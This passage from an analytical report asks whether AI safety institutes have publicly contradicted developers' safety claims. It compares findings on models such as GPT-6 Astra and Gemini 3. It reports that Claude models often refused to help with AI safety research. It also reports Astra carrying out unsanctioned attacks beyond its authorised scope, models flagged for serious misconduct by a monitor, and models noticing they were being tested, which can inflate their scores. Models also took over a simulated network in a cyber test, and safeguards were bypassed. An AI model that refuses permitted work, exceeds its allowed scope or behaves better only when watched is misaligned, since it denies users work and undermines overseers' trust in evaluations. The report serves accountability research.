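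The other argument is about breadth. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's coding work, with another model simulating the tools, and had a monitoring system flag bad behaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. Astra showed signs of knowing that it was in a test more often than Sol did (9.6% of the time, against 2.8%), which could have made its behaviour look better than it was. But Astra still did better when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had said it might be in a test. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better in ordinary coding, at least as judged by OpenAI's own monitor.

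So the claim that Astra was better "overall" can still be true despite UK AISI's result. Gooding, writing for the security company Socket the day after the release, fairly noted that OpenAI's findings showed better behaviour in the settings it had tested but did not establish that Astra would respect its limits everywhere.

OpenAI's presentation is harder to defend than its claim. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra's respect for restrictions was consistent with its own test and with other findings in the system card. But the card also contained UK AISI's account of the unsanctioned attacks, which was not consistent with that claim, and readers of the post had no reason to suspect this. The card's summary of UK AISI's findings also omitted supply-chain rates for older models, so nobody could see on release day that UK AISI's test had ranked Astra below Sol. UK AISI published that comparison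 25 days later.

If an American institute had published the same report, it would have come closer than any institute so far to strictly contradicting a domestic partner. Even that contradiction would have been arguable, because the two tests put the models in different situations.

### Google DeepMind and Gemini 3

In its December 2025 post announcing a new research partnership with UK AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemini 3 "our most intelligent and secure model to date" in a sentence about outside testing by other organisations. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a report on the model's security, so the claim can't be compared with either institute's findings. As with GPT-5.5, the words "to date" mean that testing the claim would require a comparison with an earlier Gemini model.

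### The claims compared

| Claim | Institute's own publication | Domestic | Specific claim | Incompatible finding | Same version | Comparable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet needs no ASL-3 safeguards | Yes, joint report | Yes, for US AISI | Yes | No | Unclear, pre-release version | No, weapons help mostly untested or withheld |
| Upgraded Sonnet better resists prompt injection | Yes, January 2025 post | Yes, for US AISI | Partly | No, it improved against known attacks | Probably | Partly, new attacks on one model only |
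| ChatGPT Agent work led to stronger safeguards | No, only OpenAI's | Yes, for CAISI | No | No | No, OpenAI fixed the flaws | No |
| GPT-5.5 has OpenAI's strongest safeguards | Yes, UK AISI | No | Partly | No, earlier models not compared | No, OpenAI changed the safeguards | Partly |
| GPT-6 Astra better keeps to its authorised scope | Yes, UK AISI | No | Yes | Partly | Probably close | Partly, filters off in both tests |
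| Gemini 3 is Google's most secure model | None known | Disputed for UK AISI, yes for CAISI | Partly | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |

No row meets every condition. Astra comes closest to a public contradiction, but its developer is not from the institute's own country. In the two Sonnet rows, the institute did not contradict the domestic developer.

### Institutes outside Britain and the United States

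No other institute is known to have contradicted a domestic developer, or even to have published a named adverse report on one. The bodies most likely to have done so are these:

| Body | Examples of domestic developers | Named adverse report on one |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute | Preferred Networks, Sakana AI | None known |
| South Korea's institute | Naver, LG AI Research | None known |
| Singapore's institute | AI Singapore, a national programme | None known |
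| Canada's institute | Cohere | None known |
| France's institute | Mistral AI | None known |
| European Union's AI Office | Mistral AI | None known |
| International network of institutes | Not applicable | None known |

The lack of known contradictions from these institutes is weaker evidence than it is for the American and British ones, because a report in Japanese or Korean could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Most of these institutes also publish less about particular models, and a company without an access agreement is not a partner.

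The international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its focus on evaluation methods makes open criticism of a company unlikely. In July 2025 it reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents, in which participants wanted to find problems with the tests and treated the models' scores as secondary. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The exercise covered nine languages and used two models as agents and two others as judges of their behaviour. The network's meeting in Seoul a year later also dealt with good evaluation practice, according to UK AISI's summary. Members would presumably also hesitate to sign a joint report criticising another member's leading company.

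The European AI Office differs from the others because it is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Its testers therefore don't depend on a company's goodwill as UK AISI's do. If the office found that Mistral had made a false safety claim, it could say so without risking its access to the next model, though embarrassing Europe's best-known AI developer would still be politically difficult.

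### Why there is no clear case

The institutes' refusal to give safety verdicts may explain the lack of public contradictions. They also lack an agreed standard to judge against. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly objected to differences between the British and American tests, and that some people think such tests can't support a verdict either way. A company could therefore blame the method for an awkward result.

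An institute can contradict a company without issuing a verdict, by publishing a measurement that conflicts with a precise claim the company has made, as CAISI did with DeepSeek and Z.ai. If CAISI compared an American company's published results with its own in the same way, readers would soon learn whether it was cautious about verdicts in general or about American companies.

The companies' wording explains more. "At this time", "to date" and "overall" all make a claim harder to refute, and most of the claims compare a model with its predecessor, to which the company has better access than any institute does. A lawyer might have chosen such phrases to avoid being caught out, but a careful engineer would also naturally use them, since no safeguard is perfect. Checking whether the institutes test firm claims would separate this explanation from the others. OpenAI's 0% for Astra is a firm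 claim about a particular test, which CAISI could request and run.

Often the findings match the company's own claims. OpenAI wrote that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", and UK AISI's latest cyber test supports this. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute ran Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with serious defences and no planted route in. Both models took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run by the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

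UK AISI listed several reasons for caution. The models had their safeguards off, no people were defending the network, the testers had turned off one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the results are consistent with OpenAI's own warning that its model is dangerous, so they don't contradict the company.

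Institutes and companies have also agreed about good behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging AI safety research, although two Claude models often refused to help with it. UK AISI found no sabotage by Astra either. The companies would have been happy to publish these results, which therefore do not show what an institute would do in a sharper disagreement. The unpublished evaluations would be better evidence. If most of them match the companies' system cards, the institutes have had little to contradict.

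Another possibility is that companies fix problems before the public hears of them. The UK government's factsheet on the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as the aim, with findings going to companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The quick repair of ChatGPT Agent is an example. When this happens, a strict contradiction is almost impossible, because the version that failed is gone before anyone publishes. Early fixes are good for users, and the lack of a contradiction should not count against an institute.

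Repair does not explain everything, though. OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.5 came with no published retest, and the upgraded Sonnet's weakness to new hijacking attacks was still new information three months after the model's release. Readers could better judge how much repair explains, and whether a flaw had been fixed or was just no longer discussed, if the institutes published when they reported each flaw, when the company fixed it and whether a second test confirmed the fix.

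The least flattering explanation is that the institutes withhold findings from the public. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* partly supports this, since the institute wrote there in December 2025 that it had so far "primarily shared our results within government channels and with AI companies". The trends report did not name the companies, although every system tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to UKTN (2025), a British technology news site.

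The American pattern is clearer. Under its old name, the institute published a damaging figure for Anthropic's upgraded Sonnet. In a later post on red-teaming competitions, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details than "leading U.S. models", which it did not name in that post. The institute, now called CAISI, has not published a report devoted to an American model since it was renamed, a year before the reported halt.

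None of this proves that CAISI suppressed a particular finding. It may have promised confidentiality to get access to unreleased models, and it may have found nothing that contradicted a company's claims. The publication clauses in its agreements would show whether it was free to publish. Drafts, letters between CAISI and the companies, or the testimony of former staff would show whether anyone removed or softened a finding.

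UK AISI has not contradicted a domestic partner mostly because there are hardly any British models for it to criticise, and it has named and criticised American ones. This doesn't explain the missing Gemini report, and a published result for Gemini 4 Argon would partly fill that gap. In the United States, the best explanation for the period since mid-2025 seems to be that the government institute has held back, by choice or by contract, because hedged claims and quick repairs can't account for a complete absence of reports on American models.

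CAISI could test that conclusion with little effort by publishing a list of its evaluations that gives each model's name, the test date and whether the result agreed with the developer's system card. The list would reveal no methods or vulnerabilities.
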